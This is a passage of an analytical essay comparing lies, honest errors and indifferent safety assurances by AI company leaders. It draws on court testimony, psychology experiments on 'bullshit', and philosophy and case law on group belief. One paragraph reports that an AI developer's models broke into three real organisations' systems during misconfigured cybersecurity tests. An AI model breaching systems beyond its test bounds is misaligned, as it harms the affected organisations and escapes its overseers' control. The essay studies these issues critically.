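Adler was not a neutral observer, since he was one of twelve former employees who had asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit (Fortune, 2025). But another of the twelve, Todor Markov, told the magazine that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won, so joining the brief is poor evidence of a financial motive. Adler was also asking for data, which would be equally informative whoever asked for it.

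How well the figures support Altman depends on what he meant by "mitigate". If he meant that ChatGPT responded better to people in distress, he had a reasonable case, because the rate of unwanted responses in the difficult test fell from 23 percent to 9 percent, though OpenAI designed the test and graded the answers. If readers took him to mean that the serious problems were over, the same figures count against him. A model that still fails in 9 percent of difficult conversations about suicide can do a great deal of harm when more than a million people a week have such conversations.

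There is little reason to call this assurance a lie. OpenAI had launched the improved model eleven days before Altman's post, so his claim had some basis. The published figures do not show which results he had seen, or whether staff had finished the comparison by then. He made the claim to justify a popular change to the product, a motive similar to the fourth executive's. But a company that has fixed a problem will also announce it when it wants to lift the restrictions. The evidence fits an honest overstatement, a careless claim or one made with indifference to the truth.

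Adler did not need to accuse Altman of lying, indifference to truth or honest error to make his demand. Someone who objects to reassuring people without adequate evidence could ask only what results OpenAI had on 14 October and whether they supported what Altman wrote.

### Musk and the safety cards

Musk portrayed himself in court as a leading advocate for AI safety, in contrast to a profit-seeking OpenAI, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Yet *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that he admitted he did not know what "safety cards" were, though xAI issues them. These public documents describe how a company tested a model and what risks it found.

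The article describes Musk as appearing disingenuous, which suggests that he knew more than he admitted. But AI companies usually call these documents "system cards" or "model cards", so the unfamiliar name may have confused him. If he did not know that his company published such documents, he had presumably not read them. In that case, telling the public that xAI's models were safe would put him in much the same position as the fourth executive.

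However, calling oneself an advocate for safety is different from saying that a model is safe. It is closer to the Fourth of July orator's speech, which was meant to show what sort of man he was. Musk may care deeply about the danger from AI and still know little about his company's paperwork. His answer is evidence of how closely he follows xAI's safety work, but it does not show that he gave an indifferent assurance.

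### A dismissal with reasons

Some people who say the risk of catastrophe is low have thought about it and disagree with those who are worried. One is Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." He argued that language models lacked a real understanding of the physical world, could not reason or plan properly, and were less intelligent than a cat in important respects. He has also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate others.

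Many researchers think that LeCun is badly wrong, and progress since 2024 has made his comparison of the models with cats harder to defend. But being wrong does not make him indifferent to the truth. Unlike the fourth executive, he bases his conclusion on claims about how the models work, which critics can dispute one by one. For example, a critic could refute one by showing that a language model can plan well in the physical world.

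People can also argue for a conclusion only because it suits their employer, and Meta benefited when the public thought AI was harmless. LeCun kept his view of language models after leaving Meta, which suggests that he didn't hold it because of his salary there. This evidence is not conclusive, because he later founded a company that is developing an alternative to language models, so he still gains if people think language models are a dead end.

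LeCun's argument also covers only some risks. Even if language models will never take over the world, one of them might help a criminal make a weapon or encourage a teenager to harm himself. An executive who cited LeCun when a reporter asked about those dangers would be answering a different question. If she had never considered whether his argument applied to them, his belief in it would not make her assurance sincere.

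### Leaders who admit danger

Altman has often told the public that AI is dangerous. He told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He volunteered this to legislators who were considering whether to regulate him, which suggests that he was not saying only what would calm people.

But a general admission of this kind may do a company less harm than it seems to. It implies that the technology is powerful, which investors like to hear, and it doesn't require the company to delay any particular product. In testimony to the same Senate committee that year, Altman said that he had no equity in OpenAI, and Molo later attacked him for not mentioning an indirect interest he held through another company. Being frank about one subject does not show that someone is frank about everything. A chief executive can sincerely fear what AI may do in ten years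 and still tell a colleague, without checking, that this month's model needs no review.

An admission about a particular model is better evidence. In August 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the most serious level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. In September it announced that Astra had reached the critical level. OpenAI's public statements seem to have changed as its staff learned more about the model.

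The announcement may have been good advertising, since a model that is dangerously good at hacking is impressive. But advertising does not easily explain the pause, which slowed OpenAI's own work. The company also had a reason to be accurate, because customers and outside testers would have noticed if Astra was bad at hacking. This suggests that the results influenced what the company said on this occasion, but it does not show that Astra was safe to release when OpenAI began doing so in September.

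In July 2026, Anthropic publicly disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The disclosure does not imply that anyone at Anthropic had earlier given a false assurance that the tests were isolated from the internet.

Suppose a manager at an AI company told a customer in May that all the company's tests were isolated. If engineers had checked the network settings carefully and missed an obscure fault, her statement was an honest error. If she believed it because the tests had been isolated the year before, and nobody had checked since, it was a negligent error. If she told every customer the same thing, and would have kept doing so after an engineer told her about a break-in, she was indifferent to whether it was true, even when the tests were isolated.

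## Whether indifferent assurances harm the people who rely on them more than lies do

A customer who relied on that manager's answer would have run the same risk whether the manager lied, made a mistake or did not care if it was true. An indifferent assurance does roughly as much harm as a lie through what it leads listeners to believe, but companies that lie and companies that are indifferent may differ in what they know about their own products.

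### How much the word "safe" tells a listener

Suppose AI companies build 1,000 models, 100 of them unsafe, and their tests catch 80 of the unsafe models and pass all the safe ones.

An honest executive calls a model safe only if it passes. All 900 safe models pass, along with 20 of the 100 unsafe ones, so she says "safe" 920 times and is wrong 20 times. Someone who hears her call a model safe should put the chance that it is unsafe at 20 in 920, or about 2.2 percent.

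An indifferent executive calls all 1,000 models safe and is wrong about 100 of them. Her assurance carries no information, so the chance that any one of them is dangerous stays at 10 percent, but listeners who take her for an honest executive will think it is 2.2 percent. A liar who reads the results and covers up every failure also calls all 1,000 safe, and her listeners form the same mistaken belief.

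| Executive | Models called safe | Unsafe models among them | Real chance of danger | What trusting listeners believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 920 | 20 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Indifferent | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 2.2% |
| Liar who hides every failure | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 2.2% |
| Liar who hides half the failures | 960 | 60 | 6.25% | 2.2% |

The occasional liar leaves her listeners better informed than the indifferent executive, because she sometimes admits that a model failed. A liar would leave them worse informed than the executive does only if she called models safe because they had failed, which would be very strange.

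Suppose 1,000 hospitals are each considering a different model, and will use it if they think the chance of danger is below 5 percent. If they hear from the honest executive, 920 go ahead and 20 of those get a dangerous model. If they trust the indifferent executive, or the liar who hides every failure, all 1,000 go ahead and 100 get a dangerous model. None of them would have gone ahead if they had known the assurance meant nothing. So far, the indifferent executive and the liar have done the hospitals equal harm.

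### Whether anybody knows which models are dangerous

The lying executive's company can identify 80 of its 100 dangerous models because it has their failed test results. Its engineers could quietly add a safeguard, or its sales staff could keep a failed model away from hospitals. An employee could leak the results, or a court could order the company to hand them over.

The fourth executive's company also has test results, which she has not read, so its staff could do most of the same things. The public is in more danger from a company that has stopped paying for tests because its leader cares so little about the results. Nobody there knows which models are dangerous, and the company will probably find out from accidents. Until then, employees have no answer to leak, and a court that demanded the company's records would not find one there.

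OceanGate's history gives some support to the idea that knowing about a danger can lead a company to protect people from it, even while lying to them. OceanGate hid the crack in its first hull from customers but eventually retired that hull. With the second hull, it misunderstood or ignored the warning in the readings and kept taking passengers down.

The tyre maker Firestone is a less encouraging example. If the investors who sued its parent company were right, Firestone had bad results from its durability tests for about four years before it announced a recall. Those results helped the investors in court, but the lawsuit came too late for people who had already crashed.

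A liar also has a reason to keep other people from learning the truth. She may hide reports, threaten staff who talk, or steer outside researchers away from the tests that her model failed. An indifferent leader has no particular secret to protect. She might still turn researchers away because they would delay the launch, but she does not know which of their questions would reveal a problem.

Another invented example shows how these effects could balance. Suppose the indifferent company has tested nothing but does not obstruct outsiders, who find 30 of its 100 dangerous models. The liar obstructs outsiders, so they find only one in ten of the dangerous models that her staff have not already repaired or exposed. Her company does as well as the indifferent one if its staff repair or expose 22 of the 80 dangerous models they know about, or about 28 percent. Outsiders then find about 8 of the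 remaining 78, bringing the total to about 30.

Nobody has measured the real percentage. It is probably higher in a large company, where dozens of engineers see the results and any of them might object, than in a small one, where the only people who know are the chief executive and an assistant who is afraid to object. With these invented figures, a lie from the large company would tend to do less harm than an indifferent assurance from a company that never tests, but a lie from the small company could easily do more.

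The timing of a discovery also matters. If a model gives bad medical advice, a leak a month after its release could still prevent most of the harm, but if a criminal has already used the model to start a pandemic, the leak comes too late. For the gravest risks, the liar's knowledge helps only if somebody acts on it before the release or very soon afterwards. An executive who lies about a failed test to launch on time has usually already decided not to fix the problem, so her knowledge is least useful against these risks.

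### What happens after listeners learn the truth

The hospitals trusted every executive equally because they had no reason to suspect any of them. Once people find out, they may react differently to an executive who lied than to one who never looked at the evidence. John Petrocelli, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, has tested this in several experiments. He starts from what he calls the insidious bullshit hypothesis, that people judge bullshit less harshly than lies although it does more damage to their beliefs.

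In *Lies and bullshit*, Petrocelli, Seta and Seta (2023) examined whether a warning about a speaker wears off. Participants read an advertisement for an invented gluten-free pizza and then learned that the advertiser was either a known liar or a known bullshitter. Both warnings made the advertisement less persuasive at first, and both lost some of their effect over the next 14 days. Psychologists call this delayed increase in persuasion a sleeper effect.

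Petrocelli and colleagues found that the warning about the bullshitter was weaker than the other warning from the start, but did not find that either faded faster. After two weeks, the people who had received it liked the pizza about as much as a control group did, with no statistically significant difference. If people react to safety assurances in the same way, customers who learn that an executive never read the test results may soon regard her model much as if nobody had told them.

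Petrocelli and two other colleagues then studied the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to find a statement more believable when they have met it before. This matters for companies because a safety assurance may appear in a press release, a dozen news stories and an interview. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, describes three experiments, all with students:

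- 204 students rated 42 statements, half of them false, on an 11-point scale. They rated the same statements as more likely to be true when the researchers attributed them to a bullshitter than when they attributed them to a liar. They trusted an average person most.
- 293 students first read 66 statements, some of them twice, and later rated the truth of 88 statements on a six-point scale. Some students learned before they started reading that the author had included obvious lies, or had written with no regard for the truth, while others learned this only before the final ratings.
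- 318 students did much the same, but the researchers told every group that exactly half of the statements were false.

An early warning reduced the effect of repetition in every group. A late warning also reduced it when the author had lied, but students who learned late that the author had no regard for the truth still rated repeated false statements as highly truthful. The public is usually more like the students warned late, because the reasons behind an assurance tend to come out, if at all, long after people have heard it many times.

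The result with 204 students does not show that anybody made a mistake. A liar's statements are more likely to be false than a bullshitter's, so it makes sense to trust the bullshitter more. The experiment with 318 students is better evidence of a mistake because half of the statements were false in every group. A student who considered only how likely a statement was to be false would have treated the lies and the bullshit alike, but the researchers found the same pattern.

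Even so, it is not clear that people react correctly to an exposed liar. Petrocelli told Dolan that a known liar's claims "get flagged and rejected". In the example of the 1,000 models, 90 percent of the liar's assurances are true because 900 of the models are safe. A hospital that rejected everything she had said would avoid those 900 safe models. The correct response to either executive is to return to believing that the chance of danger is 10 percent. Petrocelli's results suggest that people don't adjust their beliefs that far when the speaker was indifferent, and some may adjust them too far when she lied. If the danger is severe, adjusting too far is probably the less harmful mistake.

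Dolan does not say how large the difference between the two groups is, and it may be small, because repetition usually changes people's ratings only a little. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) analysed 567 people's ratings at intervals of up to a month. The average truth rating was 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. A difference of about 0.4 points could matter to a company addressing millions of people, but it would rarely change the mind of a hospital that has asked to see the test results.

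### How people judge the speaker

If people judge indifferent speakers mildly, more harm can follow, because executives who expect little blame have less reason to check their assurances. Petrocelli told Dolan that his team had found that people judge bullshitting less harshly than lying. *That's BS! the Effects of Intentions and Consequences on Perceptions of Bullshitters* (Cole, McIlwee and colleagues, 2020) complicates this finding. In three studies, participants read short stories about liars and bullshitters and rated their warmth, competence and morality. Participants rated liars and malicious bullshitters most negatively, and the consequences of what the speakers said had mixed effects on the ratings.

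If people mainly judge malice, they are likely to judge the fourth executive leniently, since she wished nobody any harm. The more worrying finding is that the consequences had no consistent effect on their judgments. An executive who expects the public to forgive her for not looking, even if people get hurt, has little reason to open the report. But these are brief findings from a conference poster, and people may judge the head of a company more severely than a character in a short story.

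### How often people speak without regard to the evidence

Even if each indifferent assurance did less harm than a lie, such assurances could do more harm in total by being more common. Petrocelli, in *Antecedents of bullshitting* (2018), looked at what leads people to speak with little concern for evidence. Jarrett (2018), in *The results are in from the first study*, explains that nearly 600 online participants read about Jim, who had dropped out of a race for a city council seat, and listed possible reasons for his decision. Petrocelli varied three things:

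- Half of the participants had read 13 facts about Jim, and the others had not.
- Half learned that they did not have to give any reasons.
- Half learned that people who knew Jim extremely well would score their answers.

Participants later rated how concerned they had been with genuine evidence. They admitted to more bullshitting when they knew nothing about Jim, when they felt obliged to answer, and when their audience did not know him. The obligation to answer had the stronger effect. Uninformed participants who felt obliged to give an opinion bullshitted a lot even when they expected experts on Jim to read it.

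In a further experiment, participants (234 psychology students, according to Poynter, 2018) justified their views on affirmative action, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They admitted to less bullshitting when they thought a sociology professor who disagreed with them would read their answers than when they thought the professor agreed with them or when Petrocelli told them nothing about their readers.

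A chief executive at a product launch faces close to the worst combination of these conditions. The audience expects her to say something about safety, cannot check it and mostly wants the product to succeed. At a hearing she still feels obliged to answer, but a hostile legislator with an expert adviser might make her more careful. However, Petrocelli measured how much attention people said they had paid to evidence, not whether they would have said the same thing if they had believed it was false. The third executive, who skimmed a summary and believed it, could therefore score as badly as the fourth. People who never think about evidence may also misjudge how much attention they paid to it.

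The total harm from lies is hard to compare with the total harm from indifference because the same people are often responsible for both. Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2020), in *The Bullshitting Frequency Scale*, asked online participants in the United States and Canada how often they bullshit to impress or persuade others and how often to avoid a direct answer. Among 317 people, overall scores correlated at 0.65 with scores on a questionnaire about lying, so differences in one score can statistically account for about 42 percent of the variation in the other. Some of the overlap may be due to candour, since people willing to admit to bullshitting may also be more willing to admit to lying.

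Littrell and colleagues also gave 300 people descriptions of everyday situations and asked how likely they would be to tell the truth, lie or evade. Both kinds of bullshitters were more likely to say they would lie, with correlations of about 0.4. These results suggest that listeners should have little confidence that a bullshitter will avoid saying what she believes to be false, although Webber argues that they can still trust her to do this.

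Bullshitters may also be worse at noticing danger. In another of the team's studies, people who said they often bullshitted to persuade others were somewhat more likely to claim to know things that the researchers had made up. The team later found that such people are also easier to fool (Young, 2021, *It turns out you can bullshit a bullshitter after all*). If this is true of executives, a leader who gives confident assurances without evidence may also accept them from her staff. Her company would then be less likely to learn which of its models are dangerous.

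Her staff may have a similar weakness. *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale* (Littrell, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,018 participants in total, that measured how easily empty corporate jargon impresses people. Participants rated how much "business savvy" various statements expressed, according to PsyPost's *New study finds link between receptivity to corporate bullshit and weaker leadership*. An employee who mistakes jargon for competence might not ask whether anyone has tested the model. But "our model is safe" is plain English, so the findings probably apply more to how people react to mission statements than to how they react to safety assurances.

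### From trivia and pizza to catastrophic risk

The effect of repetition on belief probably extends beyond students. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes it as robust across populations, including people aged 5 to 80, and across types of content, including marketing claims and news headlines. However, *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* notes that most studies use trivia. There is much less evidence that late warnings work better against lies than against bullshit, and it comes from a single research team's experiments with students.

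Petrocelli also points out that his 2026 experiments tested reactions to the labels "liar" and "bullshitter", or to descriptions of what the author was doing. No participant watched someone ignore the evidence. A newspaper reader who learns that an executive left a test report unopened for three weeks might react far more strongly than a student who reads that an author had "no regard for the truth". Petrocelli told Dolan that he wants to test emotional topics, such as health misinformation, because people's wishes might strengthen or weaken the effect.

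Students rating trivia lose nothing by being wrong, so the findings could change in either direction when the risk is catastrophic. A regulator who thinks a model might help someone start a pandemic has good reason to demand the test results, which would make the wording of an assurance much less important. But a member of the public can do little about the danger and may be glad to hear that somebody has it under control.

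How well the findings about speakers apply to executives is at least as uncertain. Participants who guessed why Jim left a council race had no lawyers checking their answers and no shares that would rise if people believed them. Connolly (2022), in *The Roles of Expert Power and Legitimate Power in Bullshitting Behavior*, noted that researchers had not yet examined how bullshitting relates to power. Powerful people may be more careful because they have more to lose, or less careful because nobody dares to ask what they have read.

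### A study that could settle the comparison

The comparison between lies and indifference largely depends on whether a company's knowledge of a danger protects anyone, which none of these experiments measured. In a better experiment, small teams would act as companies, each developing a product for other participants, who could lose real money if it was faulty. Each team's leader would earn a bonus for launching on time, but the product would need her assurance that it was safe.

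In some teams, the researchers would give the leader and her staff the results of a failed test. In others, nobody would receive any results unless they paid a small fee. Every leader could launch the product, delay it or order a repair, and her staff could warn the buyers at some cost to themselves. The researchers would then compare the money buyers lost to leaders who hid a known fault with the money they lost to leaders who never paid for the results. They would also have to count the faulty products that informed teams repaired, because looking only at leaders who lied and launched would leave out the main benefit of knowing about a fault.

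The researchers could separate indifference from honest overconfidence by asking leaders to commit in advance to what they would say if the test went badly. A leader who chose "safe" whether the test went well or badly, and gave the launch bonus as her reason each time, would come close to failing Stokke and Fallis's test. After the launch, the researchers could tell some buyers how the leader had reached her assurance and see how much they would pay to return the product. This would test Petrocelli's finding about late warnings on something more serious than trivia.

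The experiment would need to be large. Suppose buyers receive 20 percent of the faulty products from one kind of team and 30 percent from the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researchers would need about 290 teams of each kind, all with a faulty product. With four people to a team, that is more than 2,300 participants, not counting the buyers.

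Even then, a bonus of a few hundred dollars is a poor substitute for a product launch worth billions. Researchers could supplement the experiment with records of car, drug and medical device recalls. For each dangerous product, they could check whether the company had test results showing the danger before it gave its assurance, and how long it took to repair or withdraw the product. They would need to search injury reports as well as lawsuits for dangerous products, because a company that never tested anything leaves little evidence for a court to find, and one that lies successfully may never be taken to court.

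## Whether a company can be indifferent to truth when its employees are not

In the examples so far, one executive decided what to say. Large companies usually split this work between departments, so an assurance can be false even though nobody who worked on it lied or was indifferent to the truth.

Suppose twelve testers at an AI company find that a new model sometimes explains how to make a nerve agent. They mark the model as failed and file a report, assuming management will read it. Five people in the communications department are writing the launch speech. They have not seen the report, but they know the testers spent two months on the model, and they assume somebody would have stopped the launch if anything were wrong. They write that the model is "rigorously tested and safe". The chief executive assumes they checked this with the testers, and she reads it out.

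The testers said nothing false. The writers and the chief executive believed the sentence and would have changed it if anyone had told them about the report, so they cared whether it was true, unlike the fourth executive, who read nothing. Their error was probably negligent, because one phone call would have revealed it. It is harder to say what the company did. A single person who knew what the testers knew and said what the chief executive said would have been lying.

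### What a company believes

A company can lie only if it can believe something. Lackey writes in *Group Belief* that many philosophers think a group can believe something its members do not, and can lack a belief that all its members share. One popular version of this view, the joint acceptance account, holds that a group believes whatever its members openly agree to treat as the group's position. *Group belief*, published by Oxford University Press, gives the example of a philosophy department whose members agree to treat Jane Smith as its best applicant. None of them thinks she is, but they all expect the administration to approve her. The department then recommends her, defends its choice and tries to recruit her, so it seems natural to say that the department believes she is the best.

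Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects that this account would make it far too easy for companies to be sincere. In her slightly fictionalised example, every director of the tobacco company Philip Morris knows that smoking causes cancer. For financial reasons, they adopt the official company position that smoking is not harmful, and the company advertises this. On the joint acceptance account, Philip Morris believes its advertisements, so it is not lying.

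The same problem arises for bullshit. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, adapts another of Lackey's examples, based on the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In it, BP's executives agree to say that the chemicals they are using to clean up the oil are safe, without trying to find out whether this is true. On the joint acceptance account, BP believes that the chemicals are safe. Official statements usually repeat official positions, so on this account a company could hardly ever lie or bullshit in one, because it would have to adopt the truth as its position and then deny it.

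Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, accepts that Philip Morris is not lying in Lackey's example, but argues that it is still to blame for how it handled the evidence. If the scientific studies are part of the company's evidence, its belief conflicts with them. If the directors have agreed to disregard the studies, the company lacks evidence it should have, partly because people expect a tobacco company to know whether its products are safe. Schwengerer compares this to a physicist who protects a pet theory by avoiding every talk and article that might refute it.

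This fits the company with three departments quite well. Nobody there meant to mislead anyone, and the obvious complaint is that the company ignored a report it should have used. It fits Philip Morris less well, because the directors knew the truth and agreed to tell smokers the opposite. Calling that a mistake about evidence leaves out that they deceived smokers.

Lackey's argument may also prove less than she thinks. In a review of her 2021 book *The Epistemology of Groups*, Dunn points out that the argument works only against accounts that let groups choose their beliefs. A company's charter could set a rule for combining its members' actual judgments, such as counting a model as safe only if, for each test, a majority of testers think it passed. The company could then believe something that few of its members do, but it could not change this belief to suit a speech.

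Defenders of joint acceptance could also allow for group bullshit by using Stokke and Fallis's test of what a speaker would have said if she had believed otherwise. If BP's executives had first formally accepted that the chemicals were dangerous, they would probably still have told the public that they were safe, to protect the company's reputation. On the joint acceptance view, BP could therefore believe its statement and still be indifferent to whether it was true.

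### Lackey's account of group belief and group lies

On Lackey's own account, as Dunn reports it, a group believes something if two conditions hold:

- A significant percentage of its operative members believe it. These are the members with the authority to decide the matter.
- Their reasons for believing it, taken together, are not substantively incoherent.

For example, the second condition excludes a case in which half the members of a department support a job candidate because they think she is the best, and the other half support her because they think she is the worst and want to ruin the department.

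This gives the right answer about Philip Morris, whose directors all believed that smoking was harmful. With three departments, the answer depends on who the operative members are. The company believes that this model is unsafe if the testers have the authority to decide, and that it is safe if the people who approve speeches do. If we count all eighteen people, two thirds think the model is unsafe, but it would be odd if hiring a dozen more writers could change what the company believes about nerve agents.

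Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, quotes Lackey's definition, under which a group lies to an audience if and only if it states something to them that it believes is false and intends to be deceptive about whether the statement is true. Being deceptive includes concealing information, so a group can lie without expecting anyone to believe the statement.

Hormio also reports how Lackey separates lies from bullshit. A group that bullshits has a complete disregard for the facts, and speaks only to serve some purpose. A definition of group bullshit that matches her definition of a group lie would then have three conditions:

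1. The group states something to an audience.
2. It does so to serve some purpose, with complete disregard for whether the statement is true.
3. It intends to be deceptive about this, by presenting the statement as a report of the facts.

The first two conditions follow Lackey's text. The third adapts the last part of her definition of lying to Frankfurt's point that a bullshitter hides what he is up to. BP meets all three in the example, because its executives had no idea whether the chemicals were safe but spoke as if they knew. The company with three departments does not seem to meet the second or the third, since everyone who worked on the speech cared whether it was true. It could meet them only if a company can disregard the facts, and intend to hide that it does, when none of its employees does either.

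### A spokesperson who does not know

On Lackey's account, a group can authorise somebody to speak for it but not to believe for it. A company can therefore unknowingly say something it does not believe. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, imagines a reporter asking a drug company's spokesperson whether its slow-release opioid is safe if somebody crushes the coating. The spokesperson has no time to ask anyone, so she gives her best guess about what the company believes, which is that the drug is safe. Most of the board know from confidential tests that it is not.

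The drug company has stated something it believes to be false, but whether it lied depends on whether it intended to deceive. On some accounts of group intention, a group intends something only if its members do. The board did not know that the spokesperson was answering the question, so on those accounts the company did not lie.

Hyska then adds an executive who deliberately kept the spokesperson uninformed and the board unaware, so that nobody could say the company had intended to deceive the public. It would be strange if this trick worked, and Lackey wants an account that does not let groups evade responsibility. She could say that a company can have an intention that few or none of its members share. But she also holds that a group's states can differ from its members' like this only when people can authorise others to act for them. I can authorise you to speak for me, but not to intend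 something for me. Hyska concludes that Lackey must either give up this principle or let the drug company evade responsibility.

The company with three departments is much like the drug company before the scheming executive appears. It seems not to have lied, because nothing in it was aimed at misleading anyone. If an executive had deliberately kept the test report from the writers, she would have used them to deceive the public without their knowledge. We can blame her for that without deciding whether the company shared her intention.

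Hyska argues that groups can also be wrong about their own beliefs when each member wrongly thinks the others disagree. Suppose each of the twelve testers saw the model give dangerous instructions but assumed that the other eleven had found nothing. On Lackey's account, the company might believe that the model is unsafe and also believe that it believes the model is safe. This could explain why none of the testers raised the alarm.

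### What the company knew and what it promised

Hormio focuses less on intentions than on whether a statement fits what the group already knows. An honest statement by an expert organisation must not conflict with the organisation's knowledge, its earlier statements or the beliefs of the relevant subgroups, unless the organisation gives a coherent reason. The organisation must also form its position in good faith, using the best evidence available.

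In Hormio's main example, a fossil fuel company's scientists report to the board that climate science is reliable. The directors sincerely reject the report for ideological reasons, and the company advertises that the science is poorly understood. Hormio argues that the company is lying, because its scientists are the operative members on this question and it has publicly denied what they reported.

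The testers have the same role in our example, so the speech conflicts with what they know. But Hormio holds that employees' knowledge belongs to the group only if it is attached to the right roles and lines of communication. The scientists had sent their report to the board. If the testers' report reached the chief executive's office, or sat in a system that the writers were supposed to consult, the company knew that the model had failed. If the testers had nowhere to send it, the company arguably did not know. Awkwardly, a company could then make its statements look more honest by cutting its testers off. Hormio's requirement of good faith would count against a company that did this on purpose, but it is less clear how it applies to one that never thought to connect its departments.

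Even if the company knew, it may only have made a mistake. Hormio distinguishes mistakes from lies by how far a statement departs from what the group knew and how often the group repeats it, and treats a repeated false message as a lie. Here "safe" is far from "failed", but the company has said it only once. Repetition seems a poor sign of lying in a company like this, though, because the writers may have copied the sentence from the last speech, and a series of identical speeches would suggest that nobody checks them.

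According to Marsili, a company asserts something when an authorised spokesperson explicitly presents it as true and commits the company to it. The company must then give reasons if anyone challenges the claim, and can expect sanctions if it is false. On this account, our company plainly asserted that its model was safe. If the chief executive had said only that the model was "rigorously tested", which was true, the company would have implied that the model was safe without asserting it.

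Marsili does not think that lying requires an intention to deceive, so the company may have lied even though the three departments were innocent. On his view, a company lies, as an individual does, only if it thought the statement more likely false than true. BP had no view either way, so it was bullshitting and not lying. But Marsili leaves open how to combine the views of members who disagree. Our testers were nearly certain that the statement was false, and everyone else thought it was true. Averaging their confidence would attribute to the company an uncertainty that nobody in it had, and might make it look like BP, which never investigated.

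Lackey's work on justified group belief could also help with the question of error. Brown explains in *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence* that, for Lackey, whether a group's belief is justified depends partly on the total evidence its members have and should have had. Even if our company believed its model was safe, the testers' results would count against that belief. Its error would therefore be negligent if it could reasonably have brought those results to the people writing the speech.

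### How courts decide what a company knew

A court hearing a fraud claim against a company must decide whose state of mind counts. One approach is to look at the people responsible for the statement. In the English case *Armstrong v Strain* (1951), an estate agent innocently gave buyers too favourable an impression of a bungalow. The owner knew about its defects but did not know what the agent was telling the buyers. Mr Justice Devlin held that adding one innocent state of mind to another does not produce a dishonest one, and the Court of Appeal later agreed that there had been no fraud.

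The Fifth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, took a similar approach to securities fraud in *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004). It considered the state of mind of the officials who had made, ordered or approved a statement, or had supplied information or wording for it, rather than combining what all the employees knew. In our example, the court would consider the writers and the chief executive but not the testers, who contributed nothing to the speech. The company would have committed fraud only if the writers or the chief executive had been reckless.

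A court taking this approach may still infer that somebody responsible knew the truth. The Seventh Circuit (2008), reconsidering *Tellabs* after the Supreme Court sent it back, imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million sport-utility vehicles in a year when it had sold none. Officials who approved such an announcement would surely have known it was false, even if nobody could say which of them did. If our model had failed every test and everyone in the building was talking about it, a court might likewise infer that somebody responsible for the speech knew it was false.

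The other approach combines what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports that federal law required. The First Circuit approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. It reasoned that companies could otherwise escape liability by dividing knowledge among their staff. On this approach, our company knew that the model had failed.

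The choice between these approaches therefore decides whether the company knew that its assurance was false, but not whether it meant to deceive anyone, because combining what eighteen people knew does not establish a plan to deceive. The jury in the bank's case also had to find that the bank had acted wilfully. The trial judge said they could find this if the bank had consciously avoided learning about its duties, to the point of "flagrant organizational indifference". He told the jurors to consider what the bank had done to inform its staff and check their work.

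In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to let a jury establish a contractor's guilty state of mind by combining pieces of its employees' innocent knowledge. But it accepted that a contractor could be reckless if its structure had kept it from learning that its claims for payment were false. Courts that disagree about combining employees' knowledge can therefore still agree that a company's structure may count against it.

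### When nobody checks what the company says

Suppose two companies each build 100 models, and 20 at each company fail their tests. At the first, the head of testing has to approve every sentence about safety, and she misses one false one in twenty. At the second, nobody shows the speeches to the testers. The first company will call about one failed model safe, while the second will call all 20 safe. The employees may be equally sincere at both companies, but the second company's assurances, like the fourth executive's, don't depend on the test results.

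The second company also fails Stokke and Fallis's test if we treat its testers' findings as its beliefs, because it would give the same assurance for the same reasons whatever the testers found. A company can find out that its procedure is broken and repair it, unlike a smoke alarm with a flat battery. This difference answers someone who objects that a procedure cannot care about anything, and that the company is therefore no more indifferent to truth than the alarm is to fire. One false speech from a company that did not know about the gap looks more like negligence than indifference.

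How the company responds to a complaint is better evidence. Suppose one of the testers hears the speech and complains. If the company corrects the statement and makes the writers consult the testers from then on, it made an error. If the chief executive reads the complaint and changes nothing because the speech went well, the company is indifferent to the truth, but she is too.

A company can also be indifferent when none of its employees is. The tester's manager might pass her complaint to the legal department, which assumes the communications department will deal with it, while the communications department thinks the lawyers have approved the claim. The same thing happens after the next four launches. Everybody who handles the complaints wants the speeches to be true, yet the company keeps making the same claim whatever its testers find. It is more accurate to call the company indifferent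 than to say it made five separate mistakes. It is less clear whether this is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, since nobody is hiding anything, although the words "rigorously tested" give the public a false idea of where the assurance came from.

This does not mean that anyone in the company is as blameworthy as the fourth executive. The writers are at fault for describing tests they had not asked about. The testers are less at fault, unless they knew about the speech in time to object. The chief executive is more to blame, because she could have asked who had confirmed the sentence and could have required someone to confirm it. An executive who kept the departments apart so that she could later say nobody knew would deserve the most blame.

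Blaming only the company or only its staff can let somebody escape responsibility. Hyska recalls two of Lackey's examples. Volkswagen blamed its cheating on emissions tests on "a couple of software engineers". National Semiconductor, which had not properly tested chips it sold to the U.S. Defense Department, accepted full responsibility as a company but denied that any individual employee was to blame. Marsili's account supports holding our company to what it said, even if every employee has a good excuse. The company should withdraw the claim and compensate the people it harmed, regardless of who wrote the claim.

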